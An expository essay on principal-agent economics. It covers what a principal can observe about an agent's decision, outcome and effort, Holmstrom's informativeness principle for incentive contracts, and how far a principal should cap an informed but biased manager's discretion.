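# What a Principal Should Observe: Decisions, Outcomes and Effort in Delegation

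## What can a principal observe about an agent, and why does it matter?

In delegation, one party, the principal, leaves a choice or a task to another, the agent, who acts on her behalf. Shareholders delegate to managers, patients to physicians, and voters to politicians. Economists and political scientists study these relationships in principal-agent theory. Arrow wrote in *The Economics of Agency* (1984) that in all of them the agent picks one of several alternatives, and his pick affects the principal's welfare as well as his own. Arrow added that the problem becomes interesting only when there is uncertainty, particularly when the two parties know different things.

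*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2004) examines in detail the case of an investor who hands her savings to a fund manager. The portfolio the manager buys is his decision, the return on it is the outcome, and the research he does before buying is his effort. The state is the set of facts that determine which decision is best. In Prat's version, it is whether large established companies ("blue chips") or small technology firms will do better over the coming period. Only the manager has a forecast of this.

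### Hidden effort and hidden information

The investor may not know how hard the manager worked, a problem Arrow calls hidden action. His typical example is effort, which is a burden to the agent but makes a good outcome more likely. A landlord can't watch how hard her tenant works in the fields, so she gives him a share of the crop instead of a fixed wage.

The principal may also not know the state, a problem that Arrow calls hidden information. The agent has seen something that she has not, so she can't tell whether he decided well even if she sees exactly what he decided. For example, an investor who reads the full list of her fund's holdings knows that the manager bought technology shares, but not what his research showed about them.

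Many agents present both problems at once. *Motivating Careerists* (Liu, 2020) models a local official who privately learns whether a reform suits local conditions, decides whether to launch it, and then chooses how much effort to put into carrying it out. A bad reform always fails, while a good one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort. When a reform fails, his superiors can't tell whether the idea was bad, he put in too little effort, or he was unlucky. The official's effort comes after his decision, unlike the fund manager's research, which comes before.

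The original papers use the word "action" differently. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, uses it interchangeably with effort, while Prat uses it for the decision and calls the outcome the "consequence". So a theorem that observing "the action" helps the principal and another that it hurts her can both be true, because one may be about effort and the other about the decision.

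### Eight information regimes

An information regime is the list of things the principal will observe, and the agent knows this list before he acts. The principal may or may not observe each of three things, so there are eight regimes.

| Decision | Outcome | Effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | A saver who never opens her fund's statements |
| yes | no | no | Voters judging a health reform in its first years |
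| no | yes | no | A mutual fund investor who follows only the yearly return |
| no | no | yes | A client who sees the hours her adviser logs and nothing else |
| yes | yes | no | A pension plan sponsor who hears the manager's strategy and sees his returns |
| yes | no | yes | A central government whose inspectors follow a local reform before it has results |
| no | yes | yes | A factory owner who watches a repairman work and sees how long the machine runs, but can't tell which repair he chose |
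| yes | yes | yes | A dean who follows an assistant professor's project, yearly progress and publications |

The health reform and the two kinds of fund are Prat's examples. He notes that a reform's main provisions are public at once, while its effects take years to develop. The examples of the inspectors and the dean are adapted from Liu, who considers principals that begin monitoring the process in addition to what they already see.

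Each of these authors covers only a few rows. Holmstrom's agent supplies only effort, and the principal sees the outcome, with or without an imperfect signal of that effort. Prat leaves out effort (his manager gets the forecast without any) and asks whether an investor who already sees the return should also see the portfolio. Liu assumes that everyone can see the decision, because a government can hardly hide a major reform, and compares three regimes: observing the decision alone, the decision and the outcome, or the decision, the outcome and the effort.

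In practice, observation also varies in degree and timing, which a yes-or-no table doesn't show. Prat allows for this by giving the decision and the outcome each a probability of being observed. When Prat wrote, US mutual funds, for example, had to disclose their holdings every six months, as of a single date. A manager could rearrange the portfolio just before that date and change it back afterwards, a practice known as window dressing. *Form N-PORT Reporting* (2026), a rule proposal from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that the public now sees a fund's holdings for the third month of each fiscal quarter, no later than 60 days after the quarter ends. Amendments that the Commission adopted in 2024 would make every month's holdings public, but it has delayed their effective date to November 2027, and the 2026 proposal would keep publication quarterly.

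The SEC does not require more frequent disclosure because, it argues, outsiders could work out a fund's strategy and trade on it at the fund's expense. Prat calls this kind of argument the third-party rationale for secrecy. He contrasts it with an agency rationale, under which the principal prefers not to observe something because of how observing it would change the agent's behavior. The agency rationale would apply even if no competitor read the disclosure.

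### What the principal can work out for herself

A principal who observes both an agent's decision and its outcome can sometimes deduce, after the event, what the state of the world was. In Prat's model there are two portfolios and two states, and the return is good exactly when the portfolio matches the state. An investor who sees that the manager bought blue chips and did badly can conclude that technology firms were the better investment. If she sees only the bad return, she knows that he chose wrongly but not which portfolio he should have bought.

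The investor might also deduce the decision from the outcome and market prices. If the fund can hold only two assets, blue chips rose 4% over the year and technology shares 10%, and the fund returned 7%, then the manager must have split the money evenly. In general, with a share $w$ in blue chips, the return is $R = w r_1 + (1-w) r_2$, which the investor can solve for $w$ whenever the two assets performed differently. This no longer works with a third asset. If bonds also returned 7%, a fund holding only bonds would show the same result as the even split. Prat points out that managers in practice combine hundreds of stocks, so an investor can't realistically recover the portfolio this way. In Liu's setting, by contrast, the decision can always be inferred from the outcome, because anyone who learns that a reform succeeded or failed knows that there was a reform.

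A principal can learn about effort in the same way under special conditions. Holmstrom gives an example in which the outcome equals the agent's effort plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If the principal wants effort $a^*$, an outcome below $a^*$ proves that the agent supplied less, so she can get the effort she wants without any monitoring by penalizing such outcomes harshly enough. Usually chance has no such clear limits, and a manager may earn a poor return after excellent research or have a very good year despite being lazy.

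### Three settings that give observation its force

Observation matters to the agent only if something he cares about depends on what the principal sees. One way to bring this about is an enforceable contract. Before the agent acts, the principal sets a rule that fixes his pay as a function of what she will observe. Holmstrom writes the rule as $s(x)$, the agent's share of an outcome $x$. The principal picks the rule that is best for her subject to two constraints. The agent must expect to do well enough to take the job, and the effort $a$ that she is counting on must be the effort he would choose for himself under the rule:

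$$a \in \arg\max_{a'} E[U(s(x)) - V(a')]$$

where $U$ is his utility from pay and $V$ his cost of effort. An arrangement that meets the latter condition is incentive compatible: the agent's own best choice is the one the principal intends. The condition applies to hidden information as well. A rule for paying a fund manager is incentive compatible if he does best for himself by buying what his research favours.

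If the principal could see effort, she could drop this constraint and penalize any effort other than the one agreed, which Holmstrom calls a forcing contract. In his example, a machine repairman dislikes risk, and his effort determines how long the machine can be expected to run. In the numerical solution, an owner who sees effort pays a flat 1/4 and gets an effort of 1. An owner who sees only the running time $x$ has to pay $(1/4 + x/2)^2$, so the repairman's income depends on luck as well as work, and she gets an effort of 1/2.

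A principal can also limit the decisions the agent may take. An investor might allow her manager to hold no more than a tenth of the fund in small technology firms. The decisions she permits form the delegation set. To enforce such a limit, she has to see the decision or at least be able to check it, but she doesn't need to know the state, the outcome or the effort, or to pay for results.

Agents are often motivated less by contracts or limits than by the desire to keep their position or win a better one, which economists call career concerns. According to Prat, US law bars mutual fund managers from receiving extra pay for good returns, so a manager hopes instead that the investor will think him able and stay with him. Liu makes a similar point about politics, where nobody can write a complete contract that ties an official's rewards to the making of a policy and its results. Arrow had already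 remarked that physicians' fees do not depend on whether the patient recovers, and that much of the enforcement comes from professional ethics and reputation instead.

The settings can overlap. In *Constraining to Motivate* (2021), the principal first fixes which decisions are open to the agent and later chooses whether to retain him. But much of the theory depends on a difference between contracts and career concerns. Under a contract, the principal chooses how the agent's reward will depend on what she sees. With career concerns, the reward depends on her opinion of him, which she forms from the evidence after the fact, so she can't commit in advance to rewarding something that is no sign of ability.

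### Discipline and sorting

An information regime has two effects for a principal who relies on career concerns. The discipline effect is on how well the agent serves her now. The sorting effect is on how well she can tell good agents from bad ones, which influences whom she employs later.

A small calculation shows both. Suppose that half of all managers are able and that no manager knows which kind he is. An able manager's research identifies the better of two portfolios three times in four, while an ordinary manager's research is no better than a coin toss. Each portfolio is equally likely to be the better one. If the manager follows his research, the investor gets the better portfolio with probability 5/8. If he ignores it and always buys the same portfolio, she gets the better one with probability 1/2. A regime that makes him ignore his research therefore weakens discipline, lowering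 her chance of getting the better portfolio by 1/8.

Now suppose he does follow his research and she sees whether he chose correctly. A good year raises her belief that he is able from 1/2 to 3/5, and a bad year lowers it to 1/3. By keeping him after a good year and drawing a replacement after a bad one, she raises her chance of the better portfolio next year from 62.5% to about 64.1%, provided next year's manager also follows his research. This gain from sorting is modest here because one year is weak evidence of ability. It disappears if the manager ignored his research, since an able manager and an ordinary one would then have done equally well.

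Prat lists earlier models in which a better-informed principal gets less work out of the agent but finds it easier to identify his type, so discipline worsens while sorting improves. Prat adds a case in which seeing the agent's decision harms both, because the agent stops acting on what he knows.

### Why more information can hurt a principal

None of this would arise if the investor managed her own money. Extra information can't make a lone decision maker worse off on average, as long as it costs nothing. The statistician Leonard Savage explained why in a passage Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*: "the person is free to ignore the observation."

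A theorem that David Blackwell published in 1953 turns the remark into a ranking of information sources. As Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2020) restate it in *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games*, when there are finitely many states and signals, one source is at least as good as another for every decision problem exactly when the second is a garbled version of the first. This means that someone holding the first signal could reproduce the second by adding noise. Monthly reports on a fund's holdings rank above quarterly reports, for example, because a reader can ignore two of every three monthly reports. Many pairs of sources remain unranked because neither is a garbling of the other. Wheeler argues that even a lone decision maker can sometimes do better without free information if her beliefs are ranges of probability rather than single numbers, but he finds no mathematical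 mistake in Savage's argument.

The guarantee fails when a second person is involved. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel illustrate this with a card game from Bassan and colleagues. Two players guess the colour of a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and the second player hears the first player's guess before guessing. If they name the same colour, each gets $2. If they differ, whoever is right gets $6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, the second player does best to name the opposite colour, so exactly one of them is right and each gets $3 on average. When both have seen the card, both name its true colour and each gets $2.

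A player can lose by learning more even when no one else does. In *Osborne's* textbook example, which Wheeler reproduces, a player earns 2 when neither player knows the state and at most 1.5 when she alone learns it, because her opponent knows that she has learned it and changes his play. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) discusses a related case in which one firm sets its output first and a second firm can lose by seeing that output before choosing its own. The first firm produces more than it otherwise would because it knows that its rival will see its output and have to adapt.

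The investor is in a similar position to the firm that moves second. If the manager knows that she will read his list of holdings, he may choose different holdings. Looking can harm her only because he expects it. If she looked in secret, he would behave as before, and she could only gain.

But once he has bought the portfolio, his behaviour is fixed, and the only choice left is hers, to keep him or replace him. Savage's argument then applies to her again, and she would like to see everything. Before he buys, she might have preferred to promise not to look, but such a promise is worth something only if she has commitment, the ability to bind herself in advance to a reward rule or to not looking at something. Principals often have commitment in some respects but not others. The principal in *Constraining to Motivate* can bind herself to a set of permitted decisions but not to a rule for retaining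 the agent, because when the time comes she will keep whoever then looks better to her. An enforceable contract solves much of the problem, since it can specify beforehand how each observation will count towards the agent's pay, or that it won't count at all. In that setting, Holmstrom found that additional information about effort is valuable however imperfect it is.

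## When does more information about the agent always help?

More information can't hurt a principal who can write an enforceable contract, because she can always leave the information out of it. Holmstrom worked out in 1979 which information makes her better off.

### The contract problem

If the outcome is $x$ and the agent receives $s(x)$, the principal keeps $x - s(x)$. She chooses the pay rule $s$, and the effort $a$ that she wants from him, to maximize

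$$E[G(x - s(x))]$$

where $G$ is her utility from money. The participation constraint requires that the agent expect at least the utility $\bar H$ that he could get elsewhere:

$$E[U(s(x)) - V(a)] \ge \bar H$$

The incentive constraint is the one given earlier: $a$ must be the effort that he would choose for himself under the rule.

The agent dislikes risk. A principal who doesn't mind risk would pay him a fixed wage and carry all the risk herself if only the participation constraint mattered. But a fixed wage gives him no reason to work, so she has to expose him to some risk and, because he could go elsewhere, compensate him for it.

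To find the best compromise, Holmstrom follows the economist James Mirrlees in treating the agent's effort as a choice among probability distributions over outcomes. Let $f(x,a)$ be the likelihood of outcome $x$ at effort $a$, and $f_a(x,a)$ the rate at which that likelihood changes as effort rises. The best pay rule satisfies

$$\frac{G'(x-s(x))}{U'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{f_a(x,a)}{f(x,a)}$$

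$\lambda$ is the multiplier on the participation constraint, and it measures how much the principal loses by giving the agent slightly more utility. $\mu$ is the multiplier on the incentive constraint. If $\mu$ were zero, the right-hand side would be constant and the principal and agent would share risk efficiently. Holmstrom proved that $\mu$ is positive whenever the agent dislikes effort and effort improves the outcome. Pay is therefore above the efficient risk-sharing level for outcomes that extra effort makes more likely, and below it for outcomes it makes less likely.

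The formula is easier to read when the agent has only two options, high effort ($H$) and low effort ($L$), and the principal doesn't mind risk. Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, the lecture he gave on receiving the Nobel Prize, writes this case as

$$\frac{1}{u'(s(x))} = \lambda + \mu\left[1 - \frac{f_L(x)}{f_H(x)}\right]$$

Statisticians call $f_H/f_L$ the likelihood ratio. If an outcome is twice as likely under high effort as under low effort, the bracket equals 1/2 and the agent gets a bonus. If it is twice as likely under low effort, the bracket equals −1 and he gets a penalty.

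### The repairman's pay

Holmstrom's repairman gets utility $2\sqrt{s}$ from pay $s$, and effort $a$ costs him $a^2$. The machine runs for a random time $x$ that averages $a$ and follows an exponential distribution, so that $f_a/f = (x-a)/a^2$. The owner doesn't mind risk and earns 1 for each unit of running time. The formula then gives

$$\sqrt{s(x)} = \lambda + \mu\,\frac{x-a}{a^2}$$

To find $\mu$, consider the repairman's own choice. One more unit of effort lengthens the average running time by one unit, which raises his expected utility from pay by $2\mu/a^2$. At the intended effort it costs him $2a$. He stops where the two are equal, so $\mu = a^3$. The effort that is best overall solves $4a^3 + 2\lambda a = 1$. With $\lambda = 1/2$ this gives the effort and pay rule quoted earlier, $a = 1/2$ and

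$$s(x) = \left(\tfrac14 + \tfrac{x}{2}\right)^2$$

Holmstrom measures welfare as the owner's expected profit plus $\lambda$ times the repairman's utility. Welfare is 3/4 if the owner sees effort and 9/16 if she sees only the running time.

These two figures hold $\lambda$ fixed and let the repairman's utility vary, so they don't directly show what the owner loses. The last row of the table is a like-for-like comparison, where the owner sees effort but has to leave the repairman as well off as he is when she doesn't see it.

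| What the owner sees | Effort | Average pay | Owner's profit | Repairman's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |
| Running time only | 1/2 | 5/16 | 3/16 | 3/4 |
| Effort, with his utility kept at 3/4 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 3/4 |

Seeing effort therefore raises the owner's profit by about 0.13, from 0.19 without it. When she can't see effort, she earns less partly because the repairman works less and partly because she has to pay him for bearing risk. The risky pay rule gives him 5/16 on average, but he would be just as happy with a certain 1/4. The extra 1/16 compensates him for risk that benefits neither of them.

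### Why does she penalize bad luck?

If the machine breaks down at once, the repairman gets only 1/16. Yet the owner knows that he put in an effort of 1/2, because she designed the contract so that he would. In his lecture, Holmström finds it surprising that the best contract looks as though the principal were inferring the agent's effort from the outcome, when she already knows it.

The pay rule influences the agent's choice of effort before the outcome arrives. Suppose the principal promises the agent a little extra utility if outcome $x$ occurs. An agent who works hard collects it with probability $f_H(x)$, which determines how much the promise costs the principal. The promise widens the gap between working and shirking by $f_H(x) - f_L(x)$. Dividing this gap by $f_H(x)$ gives the incentive per unit of cost, $1 - f_L/f_H$, which is the bracket in the formula. The principal therefore gets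 the most for her money by rewarding the outcomes that would most strongly suggest hard work to someone who didn't already know whether the agent had worked hard.

This logic can lead to contracts that sometimes pay the agent less for higher output. Suppose output clusters around a low level in bad times and a higher level in good times. A result at the bottom of the upper cluster suggests that times were good and the agent slacked, so he may earn less for it than for a slightly lower result at the top of the lower cluster. Holmström considers this implausible in practice. An agent who could destroy output would also defeat such a contract by discarding the excess.

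The same logic explains insurance deductibles. Suppose a homeowner's precautions affect whether a burglary happens but not how much the burglar takes. A burglary is then evidence of carelessness, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. If the insurer is risk-neutral, the best policy therefore makes the homeowner pay a fixed amount after any burglary and covers the rest in full.

### The informativeness principle

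In Holmstrom's extension, the machine also has a part outside the repairman's control. This part fails after an exponentially distributed time with average $k$, and the machine stops when either part fails. An inspection may show which part failed.

Let $k = 3/2$ and suppose the owner still wants an effort of 1/2 and leaves the repairman's utility at 3/4. The repairman's part then causes three-quarters of breakdowns, and the machine runs for 3/8 on average. Without an inspection, the formula gives pay of $(1/6 + 8x/9)^2$. With an inspection, he gets $(1/6 + 2x/3)^2$ if his part failed and $(1/2 + 2x/3)^2$ if the other did. When the machine stops after 3/8, he receives 0.25 without an inspection. With an inspection, he receives 0.17 if his part failed and 0.56 if the other did.

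The inspection lowers the repairman's average pay from 0.361 to 0.333, even though his effort and utility stay the same. The owner saves money because running time is now a better guide to his effort, so she can make pay respond less steeply to it. After a very long run, he would earn more without the inspection than with one that cleared him.

Holmstrom calls a signal $y$ valuable if a contract that uses it can make both parties strictly better off. His informativeness principle, which the economist Steven Shavell reached independently in 1979, is that $y$ is valuable if and only if it carries information about effort that $x$ doesn't already carry. The signal carries none exactly when the joint likelihood can be split into

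$$f(x,y,a) = g(x,y)\,h(x,a)$$

so that effort affects how likely each $x$ is, but not how likely each $y$ is once $x$ is known. Statisticians then call $x$ a sufficient statistic.

The first half of the proof covers the case where $y$ adds no information about effort beyond what $x$ provides. If a contract pays according to both $x$ and $y$, the principal can replace the payments that vary with $y$ at each $x$ with a single payment that gives the agent the same average utility. His incentives don't change, because his effort doesn't affect how likely each $y$ is for a given $x$. But he bears less risk, so the single payment costs the principal no more than the average of the old ones.

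Suppose instead that $y$ is informative. Then for some outcomes $x$, the principal can divide the possible signals into a favourable group, which extra effort makes relatively more likely, and an unfavourable group. She raises pay slightly in the favourable group and lowers it slightly in the other, keeping average pay at $x$ the same. For small changes, the agent's expected utility stays the same too, but he has more reason to work. Because $\mu$ is positive, the extra incentive benefits the principal, and she can share the gain with him.

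In this theory, it makes no difference whether the signal concerns the agent's effort or his circumstances. The inspection shows how much of the outcome to attribute to the repairman, even though it reveals nothing directly about what he did. Holmström notes that colleagues' results are valuable for the same reason, since a salesman's poor month is less attributable to him if everyone else in the region had one too. In the 1979 paper, he also considers an agent who learns something about the difficulty of his task before choosing his effort. Uninformative signals are still worthless in that case, and informative ones are still valuable, barring a coincidence.

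### Weak signals and occasional checks

Even a very noisy signal need not do more harm than good, although a contract that uses it adds randomness to the agent's pay. The principal chooses how much pay depends on the signal, and as she reduces that dependence, the cost of risk falls faster than the incentive.

For example, suppose a supervisor glances into a workshop and finds a worker at his bench 50% of the time if he works as intended and 48% of the time if he slacks. The worker earns 1/4 and has the repairman's utility from pay. If the principal adds 0.01 to his pay when he is at the bench and subtracts 0.01 when he isn't, slacking lowers his expected utility by about 0.0008, while the added risk lowers it by about 0.0002. If the principal adds and subtracts 0.001 instead, these losses are about 0.00008 and 0.000002. The incentive is then ten times smaller, but the loss from risk is a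 hundred times smaller.

A signal that helps may still be worth very little. In this example the best stakes are proportional to the gap between the two percentages, so the gain is proportional to the gap squared, and a one-point gap would be worth about a quarter as much as a two-point gap. With any fixed cost of supervision, the weakest signals would not be worth collecting. Holmstrom states that his theorem shows only that a signal can't be worth more than seeing effort itself, not how much it is worth.

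Seeing the agent's effort is sometimes worth almost nothing to the principal. Mirrlees studied an agent whose output equals his effort plus normally distributed noise. Extremely low output is then overwhelming evidence of shirking. By paying a fixed wage and severely punishing extremely low output, the principal can get arbitrarily close to what she could achieve by seeing effort. This works only if there is no limit to how badly off she can make the agent, and Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic.

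The principal can also save money by checking only some of the time, either at random or only after a bad outcome, as an insurer does after a large claim. Both arrangements still give her an informative signal, so they have value before costs. When a check reveals effort exactly and she can impose harsh penalties, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough to deter shirking. Otherwise she has to check more often. For example, the repairman supplies an effort of 0.76 for a flat wage of 0.44. If the owner ignores the running time and can withhold his wage but not fine him, she needs to check about 43% of the time, because by doing nothing he avoids effort worth 0.57 in utility and risks losing 1.32 in utility from pay. If he lost twice as much utility when caught, she would need to check only about 22% of the time.

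The contract also doesn't have to use every detail a check reveals. Harris and Raviv (1979), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information*, show that under certain conditions on the noise, a pass-or-fail contract improves on any contract that varies smoothly with the monitor's reading. The agent gets his normal pay if the reading is acceptable and a low fixed amount if it falls below the cutoff. Their examples include dismissal and the refusal of an insurance claim. But their monitors measure effort with a bounded error, so a low enough reading proves shirking. Holmstrom objected to an earlier version of their work, arguing that monitors that can detect any shirking are almost as good as seeing effort directly. His own result, that a yes-or-no summary of an informative signal can still be valuable, doesn't depend on having such monitors.

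The principle also doesn't rank two different measures. A manager who has sales figures will gain from adding informative customer ratings, but the principle doesn't settle which to use if she can have only one. By the garbling test described earlier, the principal should prefer a measure to a noisier version of it. Xia (2025), in *Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, shows that a weaker test is enough. The test attaches a payment between 0 and 1 to each possible reading of a measure, which gives the agent an expected reward for each true level of performance. If the first measure can reproduce every such pattern of rewards that the second can, getting a given effort never costs the principal more with the first, whatever the agent's costs and attitude to risk. If it can't, there is some case in which the first costs more. Xia assumes that effort doesn't change how the agent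 feels about risk. Without that assumption, even garbling can give the wrong ranking.

### When is seeing effort worth nothing?

Harris and Raviv identified two cases in which the principal gains nothing by observing effort. In one, the agent doesn't mind risk. For example, a tenant farmer who doesn't mind risk could pay his landlord a fixed rent and keep the whole crop. He would then bear the full consequences of his effort, so he would choose it well, and the landlord would gain nothing by observing how hard he worked.

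In the other case, the principal can observe all the circumstances that affected the outcome. If the landlord knew exactly what the weather and the pests had done, she could work out the tenant's effort from the harvest. The contract can then set a standard harvest for each set of circumstances and give the tenant whatever he produces above it or charge him for any shortfall. This case includes situations in which chance plays no part. Harris and Raviv proved that these are the only two cases when the agent has to choose his effort before he knows the circumstances. If he dislikes risk and the principal can't observe the circumstances, she could gain from seeing his effort.

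The tenant's fixed rent works only if he can pay it after a bad harvest. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2021), in *When Is (Performance-Sensitive) Debt Optimal?*, study a manager who doesn't mind risk but whose pay can't fall below zero. They also require that investors never receive less when the firm earns more, since investors might otherwise sabotage the firm. The best contract is then debt, where investors receive everything up to a certain repayment and the manager keeps the rest.

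Suppose the repayment is 100. If the firm earns 60, the manager gets nothing, so evidence that he was lazy can't reduce his pay. If it earns 130, he already keeps all 30 above the repayment, so evidence that he worked hard can't raise his pay for that result alone. The contract can only use a signal to change the repayment, for instance by lowering it to 90 after a credit upgrade. Chaigneau and his coauthors show that this is worthwhile only if the signal is informative about effort given that earnings exceed the repayment. Other informative signals go unused, contrary to Holmstrom's principle. They mention Enron, whose investors noticed its misleading accounts only when it was already going bankrupt.

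### When small deviations aren't the problem

Holmstrom's proof also relies on the first-order approach, a shortcut that replaces the full incentive constraint with the weaker requirement that the agent have no reason to change his effort slightly. This is enough when he is tempted to work a little less, but not when he is tempted to do something completely different.

*The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb, 2019) describes an employee who can work on a sound project, shirk, or pursue a hopeless project that interests him personally. A record of his hours in the office shows whether he shirked. But if he is tempted by the pet project instead of by shirking, he will be in the office anyway, and the record is worthless. An audit of which project he invested in would help.

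They therefore propose a stricter condition, that the signal help to distinguish the intended effort from every alternative. But a signal can meet this condition and still not help the principal. In their example, an agent who works succeeds half the time, and there are two ways to shirk, each with a 3/8 chance of success. The outcome comes with a signal of 0 or 1. When the agent works, both signals are equally likely after a success. After the first kind of shirking, a success comes with signal 0 twice as often as with signal 1, and after the second kind, it comes with signal 1 twice as often as with signal 0.

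The principal would like to pay more for a success with signal 1 to deter the first kind, and more for a success with signal 0 to deter the second. Because both temptations are equally strong, any gain in deterring one is lost on the other, and the best contract ignores the signal. This requires the temptations to balance exactly. The three economists prove that when the principal can't get the intended effort with a fixed wage, a signal that meets their condition is valuable in all but a vanishingly small set of cases. In practice, the principal should find out what the agent is tempted to do before deciding what to measure.

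Holmstrom warns that if a principal is limited to simple contracts, such as linear pay rules, an informative signal may not let her improve on the best of them. Simple contracts matter more when the agent has several tasks and the principal can measure only some of them well.

### A contract she can write and keep

All of these results assume that the principal can write a contract on what she observes and that she will stick to it.

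Sticking to it is hard because of the repairman's 1/16. Once he has done his work, but before the machine has broken down, his pay will cost the owner 5/16 on average, and he would accept a certain 1/4 instead. Both would gain if she replaced it with a fixed payment slightly above 1/4. But if he expects this offer whatever he does, his pay no longer depends on the running time and he has no reason to work. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, show that when the parties can renegotiate at this stage, the principal can't get high effort with certainty. The agent sometimes works hard and sometimes doesn't, and the best contract offers him a choice between safe pay, intended for agents who slacked, and risky pay, for those who worked.

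This changes if the principal has seen the effort, even if she couldn't prove it in court. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, found that renegotiation can then make the parties better off. Suppose the owner sees the repairman's effort $a'$ and makes him a take-it-or-leave-it offer to replace his risky pay with a certain sum. The least he will accept is what the risky pay is worth to him, which depends on his effort because a well-repaired machine is likely to run for longer. Under the original rule, that sum is $(1/4 + a'/2)^2$. It gives him a utility of $1/2 + a'$ from pay, and his effort cost is $a'^2$, so he still does best to choose 1/2. The owner now gets the same effort for a certain 1/4 instead of an average of 5/16. By starting from a steeper pay rule, she could reach the profit of 0.32 that she would earn if the contract could specify effort.

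Employers often use information that appears in no contract. Holmstrom notes that contracts inside firms rarely mention what supervisors observe, and that employees often don't know what this information is. He thinks firms use it as they implicitly promised because they want to keep a good reputation in the labour market.

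## How much freedom should an agent get when only his decision can be checked?

Many principals can't pay for results. A chief executive who lets a division manager choose how much to invest sees the amount at once, but she may not know for years whether it was right, and she may be unable to tie his salary to the amount. She can still tell him in advance which amounts he may choose. Holmstrom studied this problem in his 1977 Stanford doctoral thesis, *On Incentives and Control in Organizations*, which also led to his 1979 paper on contracts.

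Suppose the best investment for the company is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and $1 million. Only the manager knows this amount, which we call the state, $\theta$. He would like to run a bigger division, so he always wants to invest $0.2 million more than is best for the company. This difference is his bias, $b$. If he invests $d$, the chief executive's loss is $(d-\theta)^2$ and the manager's is $(d-\theta-b)^2$, so large errors hurt both of them disproportionately.

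### Why every rule comes down to a list

Instead of listing permitted amounts, the chief executive might, for example, ask the manager for the best amount and invest 0.2 less than he says, to cancel out his bias. But he would then name a figure 0.4 above the best amount and still get the investment he wanted.

Other rules fail in the same way. Whatever rule she announces, the manager can work out which investments it might lead to and give the answer that leads to his favourite. He has no reason to lie only if the rule gives him, in every state, his favourite of the investments it can produce. She would get the same result by handing him the list of those investments and letting him choose. Incentive-compatible rules are therefore equivalent to delegation sets, and *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) uses this to reduce the principal's problem to choosing a set. With payments,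 she would have more options, such as charging him for large investments.

This argument assumes that each answer leads to one investment. A rule could instead assign a lottery over investments to an answer, but Anesi and Seidmann (2011), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, cite proofs that lotteries do not benefit the principal in this example.

The chief executive also has to let the manager's choice stand. If he invests 0.5, she can infer that the best amount is 0.3 and would like to cut the budget to that. But if he expects her to cut it, he will ask for more at the start. Delegation therefore requires commitment, even though it involves no payments.

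### Where to put the cap

If the chief executive decides alone, she does best to invest 0.5, and her average loss is $1/12$, or 0.0833. If she gives the manager full discretion, he always invests 0.2 too much, and her loss is 0.04. She therefore does better with full discretion, because his bias hurts her less than lacking his information would.

She can do better still by capping his investment at some amount $c$. He then invests $\theta + b$ when this is below the cap and $c$ otherwise, so the cap binds in states above $c-b$. Her average loss is

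$$L(c) = b^2(c-b) + \int_{c-b}^{1}(c-\theta)^2\,d\theta = b^2(c-b) + \frac{b^3+(1-c)^3}{3}$$

Its derivative, $b^2-(1-c)^2$, is zero at $c = 1-b$. The best cap is therefore 0.8 when the bias is 0.2, and it reduces her loss to $b^2 - \tfrac{4}{3}b^3$, or 0.0293.

When the manager invests the maximum of 0.8, the chief executive learns only that the best amount is at least 0.6. The best amount then averages 0.8, so she would choose 0.8 herself. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, derive the same condition in a more general model: the cap should be the decision the principal would make herself if she knew only that the cap binds.

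The manager gains too, since his average loss falls from 0.123 if she decides alone to 0.021 under the cap. But the informed party doesn't gain in every such problem. In *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, Melumad and Shibano (1991) found that when the two parties disagree enough, consulting the informed party helps the decision maker but leaves the one consulted worse off.

If the chief executive also forbids amounts between 0.4 and 0.6, her loss rises by about 0.0007. The manager now invests 0.4 when he wants 0.45, and 0.6 when he wants 0.55. Since all states are equally likely, these changes cancel out and he still invests 0.2 too much on average. Her loss rises because his investment follows the state less closely.

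A gap can help when low states are much more likely than high ones, because the manager then goes down more often than up. If $f(\theta)$ is the density of the state, a narrow gap raises the principal's loss as long as

$$\frac{f'(\theta)}{f(\theta)} > -\frac{1}{b}$$

Gaps in the permitted range don't help the principal unless the density falls by a factor of more than about 2.7 over a distance equal to the bias. The smaller the bias, the less likely the density is to fall that much, which fits Alonso and Matouschek's finding that an unbroken range is best when the two parties' aims are close enough. The bias may also change with the state. Ball and Gao report that if it changes strongly enough, the best delegation set in Melumad and Shibano's model contains only two decisions. A principal may also forbid intermediate decisions to make the agent gather information.

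### The ally principle

The chief executive should give the manager more freedom the closer his aims are to hers. Political scientists call this the ally principle. In the example, the amounts he is both allowed to choose and would ever want to choose run from $b$ to $1-b$.

| Bias | Best range | Loss with the cap | Loss with full discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.0087 | 0.01 |
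| 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.0540 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.0747 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 only | 0.0833 | 0.25 |

If the agent's bias is 0.3, the principal would rather decide alone than give him full discretion, but she does better still by letting him choose up to a cap. Delegating with a cap stops being worthwhile only when his bias reaches 0.5.

The principle is less reliable when there are only a few possible states. Suppose the best investment is 0, 0.5 or 1, each equally likely, and the bias is still 0.2. If the chief executive permits only those three amounts, the manager picks the right one every time. In state 0, for example, he would like to invest 0.2, but 0 is closer to 0.2 than 0.5 is. Her loss is zero because she has forbidden the compromises he would otherwise choose. Anesi and Seidmann compare this to a judge who tells jurors to convict on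 a charge only if they agree that the defendant committed that offence, so they can't settle on a lesser charge when the evidence on a serious one is unclear.

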